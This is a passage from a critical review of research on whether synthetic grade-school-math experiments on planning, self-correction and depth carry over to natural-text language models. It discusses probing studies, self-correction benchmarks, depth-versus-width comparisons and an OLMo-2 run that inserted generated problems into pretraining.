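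Larger studies have probed whole answers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces that may try several approaches before settling on an answer. The company DeepSeek had fine-tuned most of these models on traces from its R1 model. Zhang and colleagues split each trace wherever the model reached a possible answer and trained a probe to predict whether that answer was correct.

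AUC measures how well a probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones, with 0.5 being no better than chance. All the probes had an AUC above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and one scored above 0.9 on AIME, a difficult American school math competition. For a model with 8 billion weights, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.80 on MATH, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. The signal the probes detect may therefore be fairly specific to math.

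Zhang and colleagues also stopped the models as soon as the probe predicted with high confidence that an answer was correct. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, so the models had been writing more than they needed to, even though their activations already contained usable information about whether the answer was correct.

Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacks the training on long traces, did much worse than one on a reasoning model built from the same base. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the error signal. The comparison is imperfect because the two models wrote different solutions and so made different mistakes. The synthetic models, by contrast, developed an error signal from error-free solutions alone.

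### Forecasts and causes

A probe can predict that an answer will be wrong without detecting any particular mistake. Hard problems produce more wrong answers, so a probe that picks up only the problem's difficulty will beat chance. Zhang and colleagues' probe was already about 65% accurate a tenth of the way to an answer, compared with 79% at the end. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced its samples by difficulty and still found a signal within the first few tokens of the trace. Difficulty therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole signal, but a signal this early is a forecast, because the model has hardly written anything that could be wrong.

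The same distinction applies to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which covers nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. A linear probe predicted whether a reasoning trace was correct with an AUC of 0.95, while the models' stated confidence reached only 0.67. After the first step, before any error had appeared in the text, the probe's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read only that step's text. The paper interprets this gap as concealed awareness of errors. A more modest reading of the first-step result is that the internal state contains information about the whole problem, including how likely the model is to fail on it.

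Part 2.2 makes the more specific claim that the state reveals a missing input once the model has named a particular quantity. To test this on an open model, researchers would need traces in which they know where the first mistake occurs. They could then compare the probe's output just before and after that point, using valid steps from equally hard problems as a control. A sudden change at the mistake would be evidence of detection, while a signal that was equally strong from the start would suggest that the probe was predicting a mistake that had not yet happened.

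It's also unclear whether models use these signals. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, copying internal states from correct traces into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to 0%. The paper concludes that the signal is "a diagnostic readout, not a causal lever". That's too strong, because a subtler intervention that kept the output coherent might have repaired the errors. In October 2026, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* still reported that earlier work had not established whether correctness is encoded in a way that could steer a model toward the right solution.

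*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer causal evidence, but from a very narrow task. They trained a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check each attempt, and switching off as few as three attention heads could stop it from doing so. But checking a Countdown attempt only requires comparing the result with the target, which is much easier than noticing that a quantity's inputs are missing.

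### Correcting errors in natural-text models

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether models can correct errors before any fine-tuning. It used 40 checkpoints (versions saved at different points during pretraining) from OLMo-2, an open model family with sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The six test sets covered math, code, logic and general knowledge. Each problem came with a flawed solution followed by the word "Wait", and the model had to continue from there.

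Of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test set, 231 produced at least one correct answer when another model had planted the errors, and 154 (64%) did when the errors were the model's own. A combination needed only one correct answer to count, so the 64% is not the share of errors that the models corrected. The test also counts every correct answer as "reflection", including cases where the model may have ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem again.

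The trends are more convincing. Accuracy on planted errors rose with the amount of pretraining, and models increasingly pointed out the error. One early checkpoint, for example, generated "we forgot the cow!". On GSM8K, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute was 0.84 for planted errors but only 0.26 for the model's own errors. The second test was harder by design because it kept only problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. Even so, ordinary pretraining evidently teaches models to correct some errors without added retry data, though this ability seems to apply much less to their own mistakes.

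*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) examines why models often fail to correct errors in their own responses. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished response, then checked whether the model reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative loss in accuracy when the error is in the model's response. If a model gets 80% right when the error is in the user's message and 28% when it is in the model's response, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

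These models could often correct the error but didn't do so when it appeared in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui found that the usual fine-tuning data sets contain almost no phrases that signal a correction, while two of the three data sets built from long reasoning traces contain dozens or more in a typical example.

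The finding most relevant to Part 2.2 is that Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76.0% by fine-tuning with LoRA on only 5,306 traces that contained errors and corrections. This does not necessarily contradict the failure of LoRA on iGSM, because Tsui measured recovery from planted errors, while Ye and colleagues measured how many problems a model solves from the beginning. Planted errors can be easy to spot, as in one of Tsui's three test sets, which consists of trivial questions with obviously wrong answers.

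Models have more trouble correcting their own errors. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and some of these corrections may have come from getting a second attempt. The blind spot therefore seems to account for a small share of the mistakes models make in practice, and removing it might barely raise their accuracy on ordinary problems.

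*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also used LoRA, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on responses that start off topic, acknowledge the error and then answer properly. The researchers pushed the model off topic by altering its internal states and watched whether it recovered. The more correction examples the training data contained, the more often the model made a new attempt, but those attempts did not succeed more often. Drifting off topic is quite different from making a math error, so this result supports Ye and colleagues' view only indirectly.

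Reinforcement learning is a third possible source of correction. DeepSeek's report on R1, as quoted in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, describes reflection as emerging while the model interacts with the reinforcement learning environment. The OLMo-2 results suggest that much of the ability exists before then. The Countdown study is consistent with this, because Lee and colleagues used R1's training recipe and found components similar to their model's verification heads in the base model. Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly teach models to use an existing ability more often. This evidence doesn't show how the gains from reinforcement learning compare with those from retry data in pretraining.

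### Whether correction has to come from pretraining

Even if LoRA did make a natural-text model much better at correcting its own math errors, Ye and colleagues' claim could still be true. They doubt that people often write an error and its immediate correction in internet articles, since a writer who notices a mistake usually deletes it. But pretraining text also includes forum threads, interview transcripts and discussions of code, where corrections stay visible. A natural-text model may have learned correction from these, in which case light fine-tuning would only have to make it use the skill more often. Tsui's result with "Wait" fits this reading well, because a single word can't teach a model anything new.

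The other reading is that models can learn correction at any stage, and that LoRA failed on iGSM for reasons specific to that experiment. The model was tiny, its training data had contained no corrections, and it had to learn the withdrawal token from scratch. *RetrySQL* (2025), which uses retry data to train models to write database queries, applies LoRA directly to an ordinary pretrained model. The paper attributes LoRA's failure on iGSM to starting from a model trained only on error-free data.

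Both readings predict that light fine-tuning can work on natural-text models, so further successes of this kind won't show which reading is right. Researchers could decide between them by removing corrections from the pretraining data. They would pretrain one model on natural text without the passages that state something and then retract it. They would pretrain a second model on the same original text, but with an equal amount of other material removed at random. They would then use LoRA to train one copy of each model on the same retry data and another copy of each on error-free solutions to the same problems.

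The relevant measure is how much more each model gains from retry data than from error-free solutions, on problems that it solves from the beginning. If only the model that had seen corrections gained more from retry data, Ye and colleagues would be right that pretraining has to supply the skill, but ordinary text would already be supplying it. If both models gained more by the same amount, light fine-tuning would be enough to teach the skill. If neither did, ordinary corrections would be a poor substitute for retry data, and the case for adding retry data to pretraining would be much stronger.

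The filtering would be difficult, because people correct themselves and each other in many ways, and even a few missed corrections might be enough for a model to learn the skill. Recent web text also probably contains many AI-written reasoning traces full of "Wait", so an older collection of text would be a better starting point.

iGSM offers a much cheaper first step. Researchers could pretrain small models with corrections in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the solutions, worded as ordinary sentences and confined to one of the four story categories. They could then apply LoRA with retry data from the other three categories. If 1% were enough to make LoRA work, the original failure would tell us little about natural-text models, which have almost certainly seen plenty of corrections.

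## Testing the claim about depth

The claim that long problems call for many layers is a claim about how to design models, so only the ranking of models by depth has to carry over to natural text. Among models with a similar number of weights, deeper ones should do better on problems with long chains of dependencies. On iGSM, this ranking is very clear between 4 and 8 layers but much less clear beyond that, which matters because large models have dozens of layers.

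### Four to twenty layers on iGSM

Ye and colleagues trained networks with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers at two sizes, one about twice the other. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width (the length of the internal state at each token), so a deeper network of the same size has to be narrower. The table shows the percentage of hard-level problems solved by the networks of the larger size.

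| Layers | Width | op = 21, question last | op = 32, question last | op = 32, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 71.7 | 27.3 | 53.2 |
| 8 | 1,344 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| 12 | 1,088 | 99.8 | 88.0 | 81.3 |
| 16 | 960 | 99.7 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 832 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 89.7 |

At the smaller size, a 20-layer network of width 576 scored 87.4% at op = 32 with the question last. It has about half as many weights as the 4-layer network that scored 27.3%, so the number of weights can't explain the gap.

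The 4-layer network already has trouble at op = 21, a length it saw in training. It does much better when the question comes first, perhaps because it can then sort the quantities as it reads.

Most of the gain comes from going from 4 to 8 layers, which adds 55 points at op = 32, while going from 8 to 20 adds only 8. At the smaller size, the 8-layer network already scored 82.2%, and 12 more layers added about five points. Differences this small could be due to chance, given how much accuracy varied between runs in the replication by Puduppully and colleagues. However, the average over all the tests also rose by three to four points between 8 and 20 layers at both sizes, so the extra layers probably do help a little.

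The score of 27.3% may also be too low to represent 4-layer networks in general. Averaged over all the tests, the larger 4-layer network scored 68.6% and the smaller one 72.2%, whereas at every other depth the larger network did better. Something may have gone wrong in training the larger 4-layer network, which was the widest of all; perhaps the learning rate didn't suit it. The smaller 4-layer network was still more than 20 points behind the 20-layer networks on average, so the ranking seems to hold.

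Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. If the iGSM curve held for such models, they would be on its flat part for problems of this length. Grade-school problems also tend to have shorter chains. In Betty's wallet problem, no chain goes back more than two steps from the question. The experiment is a good reason to avoid 4-layer models, but it gives little evidence about whether 60 layers are better than 40. Natural-text models may need more layers than iGSM models for the same problem, because they also have to work out what the text refers to.

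### How extra layers could help with planning

Each time a transformer runs through its layers, a result from layer 10 can feed layer 11 but not layer 9. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another before the model picks its next token.

Ye and colleagues propose that the model uses its layers to trace the dependencies back from the question. In the marsh problem, the goal is to find the number of organs per salt marsh. The manatees per salt marsh and the organs per manatee are one step back, and the salivary glands and ilea per manatee are two steps back. If the proposal is right, the model should identify the first pair in earlier layers than the second.

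To check this, they applied their probe for necessary quantities to every layer, not just the last, and sorted those quantities by distance from the question, up to eight steps. The probe did well mainly on quantities near the question at early layers, and also on distant ones at later layers.

This fits the proposal, but the test has two weaknesses. It covers only quantities that are necessary, so it measures hits but not false alarms. A probe that answered "necessary" more readily at later layers would produce a similar pattern. The probe also has to name each quantity, so the result may show only that longer paths take more layers to trace, not that the model traces them while planning. An intervention would be more convincing. For example, researchers could disrupt a middle layer at the end of the question and check whether the model then leaves out mainly the distant quantities.

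### Two disclaimers and Davis's objection

Ye and colleagues qualify the claim. They say the model would need fewer layers if the training solutions spelled out the backward reasoning (to get X, I need Y, so I'll compute Y first), because it could then plan in writing, but ordinary math solutions often leave this reasoning out. They also say that planning over *t* steps doesn't necessarily take *t* layers, because a single layer might perform several steps, possibly with lower accuracy.

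There is good evidence that a network doesn't need as many layers as a problem has steps. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small networks to follow a chain of references through a sequence of letters. A 6-layer network followed chains of 32 references with 99.6% accuracy, while a 3-layer network managed 73.0%. A network could do this by doubling the distance it covers at each layer. The first layer would link each item to the next one in its chain, the second to the one two steps away, the third to the one four steps away, and so on. Five doublings cover 32 steps, so the number of layers might have to grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

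Davis argues that without these disclaimers, the claim would have the startling consequence that a transformer of reasonable fixed depth could never write a mathematical proof or a legal brief that requires a long chain of reasoning. He thinks the disclaimers leave nothing of interest and "entirely vitiate" the result for the way people actually use large language models.

The startling consequence doesn't follow even from the unqualified claim. Depth limits how much work a model can do between one token and the next, but a model that writes out its steps can build each on the ones before. A very long proof may therefore require only a little planning at each point. The claim still has content after the disclaimer about several steps per layer, which changes how many layers a problem needs but doesn't remove the need for depth. The 4-layer network still failed on most of the longest problems.

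Davis has a much stronger case on written planning. The long traces of reasoning models often include the backward reasoning that iGSM solutions lack, so these models may be able to make up for having fewer layers by writing more. His objection is therefore stronger now than it was in 2024. It reduces the claim about depth to a tradeoff, in which a shallower model may have to write more tokens to reach the same accuracy. This could still matter to a developer, but a deeper model takes longer to produce each token, so it isn't obvious which design would be cheaper to run.

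### Why average loss could hide the effect

OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper seems to contradict the depth result. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as finding that performance depends mainly on a model's number of weights and only weakly on its shape. The report contrasts this with a 2022 study by Tay and colleagues, which found that deeper, narrower models do better on downstream tasks.

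The scaling law concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over all the text. Suppose that 1% of the tokens belong to math solutions, and that planning matters for one in ten of these, such as the token that names the next quantity. If a deeper model's loss were lower by 1 on those tokens, a very large improvement, its average loss would fall by only 0.001. But in a test of whole solutions, one badly chosen quantity is enough to make a solution wrong. Depth could therefore have a large effect on reasoning while barely changing the average loss.

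To show that loss really does miss an effect of depth, researchers have to compare models of different depths that have the same loss.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested the effect of depth in small models trained on web text. They varied the depth within each of three model sizes (41, 134 and 374 million weights) and fine-tuned the models on four language tasks, such as translating sentences into formal statements of their meaning. Deeper models generally did better on combinations of words or structures that were not in the fine-tuning examples.

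They then repeated the comparison at equal perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. They matched each shallow model with earlier checkpoints of the deeper models that had the same perplexity. The deeper models still generalized better, despite having trained for less time. So depth can make a difference that doesn't show up in the loss, at least on language tasks.

### Depth against width on natural text

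In the same study, accuracy on three of the four tasks leveled off after between two and six layers. Depth helped mostly when a familiar word appeared in a new role, and even the deepest models failed systematically on new sentence structures. Petty and colleagues concluded that developers could make models shallower than usual without losing performance.

Perplexity also leveled off, but the best depth increased with size, from 5 layers at 41 million weights to 12 at 134 million and 24 at 374 million. A one-layer model had up to twice the perplexity of the best model of its size. Shape evidently affects loss when a model is shallow enough, so the scaling-law finding can hold only within a range of shapes.

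The role of depth is harder to isolate in these models because the deeper ones also had more attention in total. To make the deeper models narrower, Petty and colleagues shrank only the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, and kept the attention part the same in every layer. The extra attention could account for some of the gain.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison at a more realistic size while developing small language models for the Chinese company Bilibili. They trained one model with 36 layers and a wider one with 9, each with 1.01 billion weights outside the embeddings. The deeper model scored consistently higher on an average of six benchmarks. This result provides some evidence that natural-text models keep benefiting from depth past the point where the iGSM curve flattens. But Li and colleagues compared only one pair of models, used no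 benchmark that focuses on math, and did not establish where the benefit ends.

Comparisons of published models cover more cases but control for far fewer differences between models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at 132 base models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones scored higher, even after controlling for other measures of scale. But these models differ in their training data, which can have a large effect on scores. When Li and colleagues added 7% instruction data to the last phase of a training run, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 28.9%. If developers of deeper models also tend to use better data, the correlation would exaggerate the effect of depth.

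There is also a clear counterexample in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), though it doesn't come from natural text. The paper studies latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal states back in as input instead of writing its steps in words. Among models of a fixed size trained from scratch, those with 2 and 4 layers exceeded 90% accuracy, while those with 8 and 12 layers scored 10 to 20 points lower. Adding layers to models that were too narrow didn't help much either, and the best of these reached 68.3%. Feeding the states back may already give the model extra sequential steps, so it gains more from width. If so, the ranking in the iGSM experiment may hold only when a model has no other way to get those steps.

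### Adding depth without adding weights

Researchers can also separate depth from size with looped models, which run the same layers several times and so gain depth without gaining weights. Saunshi and colleagues tested looped models on their own simplified version of iGSM, which uses symbols instead of English, arithmetic modulo 7, and dependency graphs at most four levels deep.

Ordinary networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers scored 24.5%, 54.0%, 71.3% and 73.2%. A single layer looped eight times also scored 73.2%, with an eighth of the 8-layer network's layer weights. This is strong evidence that the benefit on such problems comes from depth rather than extra weights. Accuracy barely rose after four layers, which may be related to the limit on the graphs' depth.

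They then pretrained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of natural text. The full model had 24 layers and a billion weights. The looped models had 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers and repeated them to reach a depth of 24. Their perplexity was worse than the full model's, but on reasoning tasks, including math word problems, they came much closer to it and sometimes did better.

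This is probably the best evidence from natural text for the depth claim, and it also supports the argument that the effect can fail to show up in the loss. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so going from 12 to 24 layers would help about as much as going from 6 to 12. Each added layer helps less, but there is no sharp cutoff. The main weakness is that looping also increases the computation per token. Without a comparison to a wide, shallow model that uses the same computation, we can't tell how much of the looped model's advantage over an unlooped one depends on doing the steps in sequence.

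*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) shows how experiments with repeated layers can mislead. A model with 543 million weights, which applies two blocks of layers up to four times, predicted text better with each additional iteration. Its accuracy on the next token rose from 55.9% after one iteration to 58.4% after two. But the result hardly changed in a control that always applied the blocks eight times and varied only the number of distinct iterations. The paper concludes that most of the apparent gain does not come from genuine depth. Stopping a trained model early also makes it run in a way its training didn't prepare it for, so worse predictions are to be expected. Saunshi and colleagues avoided this problem by training the shallow and looped models separately.

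### Whether harder problems use later layers

If models trace dependencies layer by layer, harder problems should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen models. They skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B while it processed GSM8K problems and measured how the rest of the computation changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later tokens. Skipping one in the second half affected the prediction of the current token but had almost no effect on later ones. The second half seems mostly to refine the choice of the next word rather than produce results that the model uses later.

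This agrees fairly well with Qu and Gomes's work on a related 80-layer Llama model, which appeared to select the required operations between layers 22 and 36. Even if only the first half of such a model is available for planning, that leaves 40 layers, far more than iGSM models needed.

Csordás and colleagues then calculated a depth score, the average position of the layers that influence later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of MATH problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They conclude that the models apply a fixed amount of processing regardless of the problem.

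That is evidence against the proposed mechanism in natural-text models, but it isn't very strong. They used only 20 examples per difficulty level. A MATH problem can be hard because it needs an unusual idea, even if its chain of dependencies is short. They also measured the score at several points in the answer, whereas the planning claim is about the moment before the first step. And depth could be essential without varying from one problem to another, since a fixed set of layers might be deep enough to handle every problem in the test.

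A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on transfer. Csordás and colleagues trained networks from scratch on generated math problems and found that later steps of a calculation used later layers. In a Llama model that they fine-tuned instead, most examples did not show this pattern. So models may learn layer-by-layer processing from pure math training but mostly not from natural text. The networks also used more of their layers on the answer when they didn't have to predict the text of the question. Natural text is full of words that a model can't predict with certainty, and estimating their probabilities may take up layers it could otherwise use for reasoning. However, the analysis of the networks trained from scratch covered only four examples.

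Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In one of their measures, the effective depth is the number of layers up to the point where the network switches from erasing parts of its internal state to strengthening what is there. The effective depth stayed at roughly the same share of all layers as models grew, and it did not consistently increase from everyday text completion to GSM8K to the AIME competition.

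Their figures do contain a hint of an effect. By this measure, all six general-purpose models without long-trace training used three to five more layers on GSM8K than on text completion. But none used more layers on AIME than on GSM8K, so the difference may reflect the type of text rather than the amount of reasoning. The measures also give different results. On GSM8K, the effective depth of the 32-billion-weight base model is 73% of its layers by one measure and 94% by another. For one small reasoning model, a third measure puts the effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable.

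According to Csordás and colleagues, however, earlier studies found that models tolerate the removal or swapping of layers surprisingly well on most tasks, but not on math. One study removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The depth claim predicts that math would be more sensitive, but the difference could also come from the length of the answers. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, whereas a math solution may take a hundred. If removing layers gave each token an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong token ruined the solution, only about 37% of hundred-token solutions would survive. A fairer comparison would use non-math tasks with equally long answers that a program can check.

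### Learning rate, training length and written reasoning

Even a direct comparison of deep and shallow models can mislead if it uses a single learning rate. Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights at two rates, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and the higher rate gave a stable and significant advantage throughout. Deep and wide models may do best at different rates, so one shape could look better at reasoning only because the rate suited it. Li and colleagues don't mention tuning the rate separately for their 36-layer and 9-layer models.

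The length of training can matter as much. Li and colleagues trained a 1.9-billion-weight model whose MMLU score stayed near 26 for the first trillion tokens, then jumped to about 33 within the next 200 billion, with no change in the data mixture. They can't explain the jump. If a deep model and a wide one made such a jump at different times, their ranking would depend on when the researchers stopped training.

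Written reasoning is harder to control for because it can replace depth. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces and found no increase in effective depth. They attribute the trained versions' better reasoning to the longer text. Two models of different depths could therefore reach the same benchmark accuracy if the shallower one wrote more, and a comparison that ignored trace length would not show the difference between them.

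A direct test of the claim would pretrain models of equal size but different depths on the same natural text, with a separately tuned learning rate for each and more than one run. Each model would then solve problems set in ordinary stories with known dependency graphs, once with short solutions and once with the planning written out. The problems would vary in the distance between the question and the farthest quantity needed to answer it. If Ye and colleagues are right, the shallow models should fall further behind as the distance grows, and should catch up when they write out their planning.

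## Training natural-text models on the generated problems

Researchers can also train a natural-text model on iGSM problems, either by adding them to its pretraining data or by fine-tuning the pretrained model on them, and then check whether it behaves like models trained only on iGSM. The generator still supplies the labels needed for probing.

Training a natural-text model on a mixture that includes the generated problems isolates the effect of training on a single task. A synthetic model can use all its weights for iGSM, while a natural-text model also has to predict web pages and code, and may already have other ways of solving word problems. If a finding disappears in the mixture even though the model has seen plenty of generated problems, it depended on training without other data. If the finding remains, the generated problems may still have caused it, so the test can't show whether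 natural math text alone would produce it.

### iGSM problems in the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B-Exp

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran what they call a "first case study" of how well results from restricted synthetic data transfer to real-world training runs. They pretrained OLMo-2-1B-Exp, a 1.5-billion-weight model, on 210 billion tokens of mostly web text. They replaced 0.09% of this text (180 million tokens) with 500,000 medium-level iGSM problems (op ≤ 10).

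They compared it with OLMo-2-1B, which has the same architecture, started from the same random weights and was trained on the same text in the same order, apart from the insertions. Each model received three solved examples in the prompt and then a new problem. There were about 8,000 test problems at each op, and none of their solutions had appeared in the training data. All 23 possible answers were equally common, so guessing would score 4.3%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

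| op | With iGSM in pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 40.4 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 26.7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 11 (beyond training) | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| 12 (beyond training) | 6.4 | 2.6 |

The model clearly learned from the generated problems, even though they were a tiny share of its training data. At op = 5, it solved about half the problems, while the model trained without generated problems did little better than guessing. Bordt and Pawelczyk also report that the model had a small but statistically significant ability to solve problems longer than those in training.

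That ability is very small. If the model guesses whenever it can't solve a problem, it solved about 5% of the problems without guessing at op = 10, 3% at op = 11 and 2% at op = 12, and most of its correct answers at op = 12 would be lucky guesses. With 8,000 problems per length, even the 2% is too large to be explained by which problems happened to be chosen.

### The comparison with the GPT-2 models

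Bordt and Pawelczyk find their model's behavior "interestingly similar" to that of the GPT-2 models in Part 2.1, because both solve some problems beyond the training range and both can write the shortest solution. They acknowledge that their model is less accurate. I think the resemblance is weak, because the accuracy curves have different shapes. The GPT-2 models solved almost every problem up to the longest training length, and their accuracy declined only beyond it. OLMo-2-1B-Exp's accuracy declined from op = 2 onward and had nearly reached the level of guessing by the end of its training range, so it never mastered the task that the GPT-2 models extended to longer problems.

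The only evidence on unneeded steps is one solution the model wrote for a problem with op = 11. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe it as minimal and take it as a sign that the model isn't using shortcuts. They don't report the number of unneeded steps across the test set.

The example is also a poor test of minimality. All six quantities stated in the problem, such as the number of owls in each otter pool, are necessary, so the model had no stated distractor to leave out. The correct answer is also weak evidence that the model handled the problem's long chain of dependencies. Five of the ten quantities in the shortest solution are used only to find the number of zebra paddocks in an aquarium. The solution then multiplies this number by the number of bones in each zebra paddock, which is zero because the problem mentions no animals there, so an error in any of those five quantities would not have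 changed the final answer. Puduppully and colleagues found that multiplication by zero often hides mistakes in this way.

The experiment included no probing, so it doesn't test whether the model identifies the necessary quantities before it writes, or whether it detects its own errors. It also doesn't compare models of the same size but different depths. Of the findings from Parts 2.1 and 2.2, it provides direct evidence only on accuracy beyond the training range, plus one anecdote about minimal traces.

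Even the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret, because it could come from mixing iGSM with natural text or simply from too little training on iGSM. The medium-level GPT-2 models were trained on about 39 billion tokens of iGSM, more than 200 times as many as OLMo-2-1B-Exp. Training a small network on only the same 500,000 problems would take little compute and would separate the two explanations. If the network also solved few problems at op = 10, the shortage of training would explain most of the drop. If it solved nearly all of them, the natural text must have interfered.

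Model size also mattered more than it does for models trained only on synthetic math. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights on the same mixture. The smallest did poorly even on the simplest problems, although a GPT-2 with 124 million weights can master op = 15 when it trains on iGSM alone. The 546-million-weight version did better than the larger model that had seen no iGSM problems, and the 2.7-billion-weight version did better still. A network big enough to learn the skill from iGSM alone may therefore be too small to learn it from rare examples in ordinary text.

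Larger models can do the easiest problems without any iGSM training. A checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, pretrained without the insertions, solved about 80% of problems at op = 1 after seeing three examples. Such problems require little more than understanding the format, so this result is little evidence about planning. However, studies with larger models have to subtract the accuracy those models reach without iGSM training.

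### How ten experiments shared one training run

Adding the iGSM problems was one of ten experiments in the same training run. Others inserted facts about fictional entities, answers to benchmark questions or hidden trigger phrases. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. The run took 15 days on eight GPUs, so sharing it saved a lot of compute compared with running each experiment separately.

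The risk is that one experiment changes the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if each outcome has the same distribution no matter which of the others are in the run. Testing this directly would require many full pretraining runs, so they used short ones instead. They took a saved checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, trained it for 100 more steps with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text, and measured the outcomes of the other experiments as well. They repeated this for each experiment and then once with all the data together. (They left out one experiment on memorization, which depends on certain texts being absent from the whole run.)

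Training on the iGSM data raised accuracy on iGSM at op = 1 by 45.4 percentage points, while data from the other experiments had only small, statistically insignificant effects. Ordinary benchmarks served as a check that the method can detect interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

A hundred steps is too few to show interference that builds up slowly, and accuracy at op = 1 doesn't measure effects on long problems or on internal states. But interference is probably a minor worry here, because trigger phrases and fictional facts have so little to do with dependency graphs. The model's overall quality also hardly changed. On 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments had touched, accuracy was 55.2% with the experiments and 55.5% without.

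Researchers could run the missing tests on this pair of models, since their checkpoints are public and they differ only in the inserted data. They could apply V-probing to both at op = 3 to 5, where OLMo-2-1B-Exp solves 50–75% of problems. If the probing found the necessary quantities only in OLMo-2-1B-Exp's states, the generated problems would have produced the early information. If it found them in both models' states, ordinary pretraining would probably be enough to produce that information, even in a model that can't yet use it to solve the problem. A further run with 1% or 5% of iGSM data could show whether the accuracy curve approaches that of the synthetic models.

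### Fine-tuning an existing model on iGSM

Fine-tuning a model that somebody else has already pretrained takes much less compute. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open model specialized in math, to find out whether developers should fine-tune on easy or hard problems.

They began with OpenMath, a large collection of math problems with worked solutions, and measured each problem's difficulty by the length of its solution. Fairly easy problems worked best in small training sets, and harder ones worked best in large sets.

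They then used iGSM to find out why, since op gives exact control over difficulty. They first trained the model on 10,000 or 14,000 short problems to introduce it to the task. They then fine-tuned copies of it, each on problems with a single op, varying the number of problems, and tested each copy on problems from op = 2 to op = 20. The pattern from OpenMath appeared again, more clearly.

Testing each length separately suggested two causes. Copies trained on easy problems improved on short problems but got worse on long ones. Copies trained on very hard problems with too little data got worse at every length, even though their training loss had leveled off. More data reduced the second decline but had little effect on the first.

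Liu and colleagues relate the two causes to an upper bound on a model's loss on test problems. Apart from a small remainder, this loss is at most the training loss plus two terms. The first term grows with how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point and shrinks with more examples. The second grows with the difference between the training and test problems. Their explanation works only if harder problems move the model further, which they acknowledge the bound doesn't imply.

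The agreement between iGSM and OpenMath is encouraging for using generated problems in place of natural ones in fine-tuning research. But it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because Liu and colleagues already knew the pattern they were trying to reproduce. Both experiments also start from a model pretrained on natural text, so they compare types of problem but not types of pretraining. They measure only accuracy and don't test planning, error signals or depth.

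Ye and colleagues trained their models on problems of every length up to a limit, and the models could also solve longer ones. Here, fine-tuning on easy problems of one length made the model worse on longer ones. The results are compatible, but they suggest that whether a model learns a skill that extends to longer problems depends on the mix of lengths in training.

### Simple examples in reinforcement learning

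In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study the mix of lengths. They ask when reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer teaches a model to solve a problem step by step.

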